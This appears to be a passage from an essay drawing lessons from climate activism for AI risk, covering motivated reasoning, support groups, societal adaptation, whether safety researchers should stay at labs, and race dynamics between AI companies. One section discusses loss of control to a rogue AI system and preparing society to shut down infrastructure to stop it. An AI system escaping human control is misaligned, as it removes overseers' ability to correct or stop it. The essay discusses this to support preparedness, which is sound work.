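Hope that somebody else will solve the problem can reduce effort on AI as easily as on climate change, because both outcomes depend partly on people who might leave the work to others. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. In an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he calls this motivated reasoning that let him go on with work he loved.

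AI also brings a new version of this hope, that future AI systems will make AI safe. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that if people could be confident this would work, they would already have solved the problem.

A nurse who leaves alignment research to people trained for it is being sensible, not making an excuse. But she would be repeating Bengio's mistake if she also left the politics to them, since voters can do as much about the politics as researchers can.

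The case for group practices depends on people feeling alone with their distress and feeling better if they share it, not on the odds of success or the kind of harm they fear. About a third of Greenberg's respondents reported loneliness. Such groups could plausibly help people worried about AI about as much as they help climate activists, though researchers have yet to measure properly how much that is.

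Organisers would need to change some details. People who compete for the same few fellowships may not want to admit to one another that they are struggling, and staff at AI companies may have secrets to keep. Sharing feelings also won't fix short contracts, which may cause much of the strain. Macy's rule that nobody replies to what is said in the circle protects someone who is grieving. But if a participant says that everyone will be dead in three years, the rule stops anyone from questioning it, and the others may go home more certain than the evidence allows. A group could avoid this by discussing forecasts on another evening, when people are free to disagree.

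### Adaptation as surrender

For years, climate campaigners avoided talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls, because it sounded like giving up. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that campaigners' reluctance left adaptation late and underfunded where people needed it most.

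The campaigner sees a similar reluctance in AI safety, and recommends Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Bernardi and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who can use them. They divide it into three kinds and illustrate them with criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff:

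- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding staff contact details.
- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to spot such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what they have stolen.

Bernardi and colleagues mainly argue that prevention gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Governments can supervise a few companies, but supervising every small developer would be impractical and intrusive. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day may remain workable while older capabilities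 spread beyond anyone's control, so their argument is compatible with the campaigner's point about the handful of leading companies.

Adaptation requires a society that survives the harm and can respond to it. Societies can survive fraud, cyberattacks and election manipulation, but nobody would be left to respond to extinction. When Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, they choose a gradual case in which people come to rely on AI to make decisions and still have time to react.

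Adaptation may also help to prevent the worst case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that researchers have done very little work on how to handle a loss of control because they assume that nobody could. Stopping a rogue system might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, so the paper recommends preparing society for the damage this would do. A government would find it easier to switch off data centres if it knew that hospitals and water supplies would keep working.

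Gore's old worry still needs an answer. Bernardi and colleagues argue that one benefit of adaptation is that it could let developers release models more openly with less harm. If developers did so and the defences failed, adaptation would have added to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents resilience as an extra layer on top of technical safeguards, with examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Companies also have little reason to pay for defences that mostly benefit others, a problem that *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) addresses. With those cautions, this climate lesson applies to most AI harms, but it applies to extinction only until control is permanently lost.

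### When more effort makes things worse

Climate action usually cuts emissions even when it is inefficient, so climate researchers can usually treat more action as better, despite exceptions such as campaigns against nuclear power that kept coal plants open. In AI, people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about whether some of the main ways of trying to prevent it make it more likely.

Fear of AI helped create two of the companies now competing to build it. In a February 2015 blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 1", Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, wrote in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that they started the company because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and weren't confident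 that this would go well. They may have been right that careful people should build it, but frightening more people into such efforts would not necessarily have made anyone safer.

Bengio now urges employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Coxon had already left the industry altogether, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported. Hubinger, who shares much of Coxon's alarm, still works at Anthropic.

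The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the case for staying, since researchers inside OpenAI raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and in his letter he invites readers to join such efforts. He argues that LawZero can take a safer path because it has no shareholders, but OpenAI also began as a non-profit, so that status alone does not guarantee safety.

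Suppose Farah does safety research at an AI company, and her work lowers the chance that its next model causes a catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. If her work also lets the company release two such models in the time one would have taken, the combined chance is about 1.6%, and she has made things worse. If she resigned and a less careful successor let the chance for a single model rise to 2%, she should have stayed. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities. Her fear gives her a reason to act, but she can't use it to work out whether to stay or resign.

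This also limits what can be learned from the climate studies. Many of them count petitions, letters or donations, on the reasonable assumption that more is better. If a similar study led twice as many people to work on AI safety, the result would not show whether their work had reduced the risk.

### Inevitability as a reason to race

A climate doomist who thinks 2°C of warming is unavoidable has nothing to gain by causing it first, but people who think powerful AI is unavoidable may want to build it before someone worse does. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

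The reasoning can be sincere and still lead to disaster. Suppose the head of a company thinks that AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if her company builds it, 30% if a rival does and none if nobody does. If she thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to go ahead when she holds back, building looks safer to her, because 30% multiplied by that probability is more than 20%. If the rival's head thinks the same about her, both build, though both would rather that neither did. At least one of them must also be wrong about whose AI is safer. Bengio reports that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally.

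Several studies have found that powerful people treat AI's development as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of 2024 essays by Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argues that both make human-level AI look like the natural destination of human progress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. She found that Senator Richard Blumenthal, and implicitly Altman, dismissed a pause on the grounds that AI's development was inevitable.

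The same belief can also make people give up. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that some academic critics of AI have come to see reform as futile. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a response between the two among his former colleagues. They had resigned themselves to the race and went on building AI, while trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

Many Americans point to China as the reason the AI race can't stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race with China began largely as a fiction, which helps American companies avoid regulation, and that the real race is among those companies. But it also quotes journalists who recalled that President Biden's senior officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. Even a rivalry that began as a fiction can become real once one side acts on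 it. The climate campaigner remembers her own movement treating China as a wrecker, and China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. She doesn't suggest trusting China without verification.

Frightening forecasts do little to slow this kind of race. If the company head in the example doubled both her estimates, to 40% and 60%, she would still build whenever she thought her rival was more than two-thirds likely to build. Evidence that the rival would stop could change her mind. Altman and Amodei both called for slower development in September 2026. But in his speech at the UN Security Council that month, Bengio said that the companies admit the danger and describe themselves as locked in a race. He recalls in his letter that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first.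 A company that wanted to leave the AI race would need a way to check that the others had stopped too.
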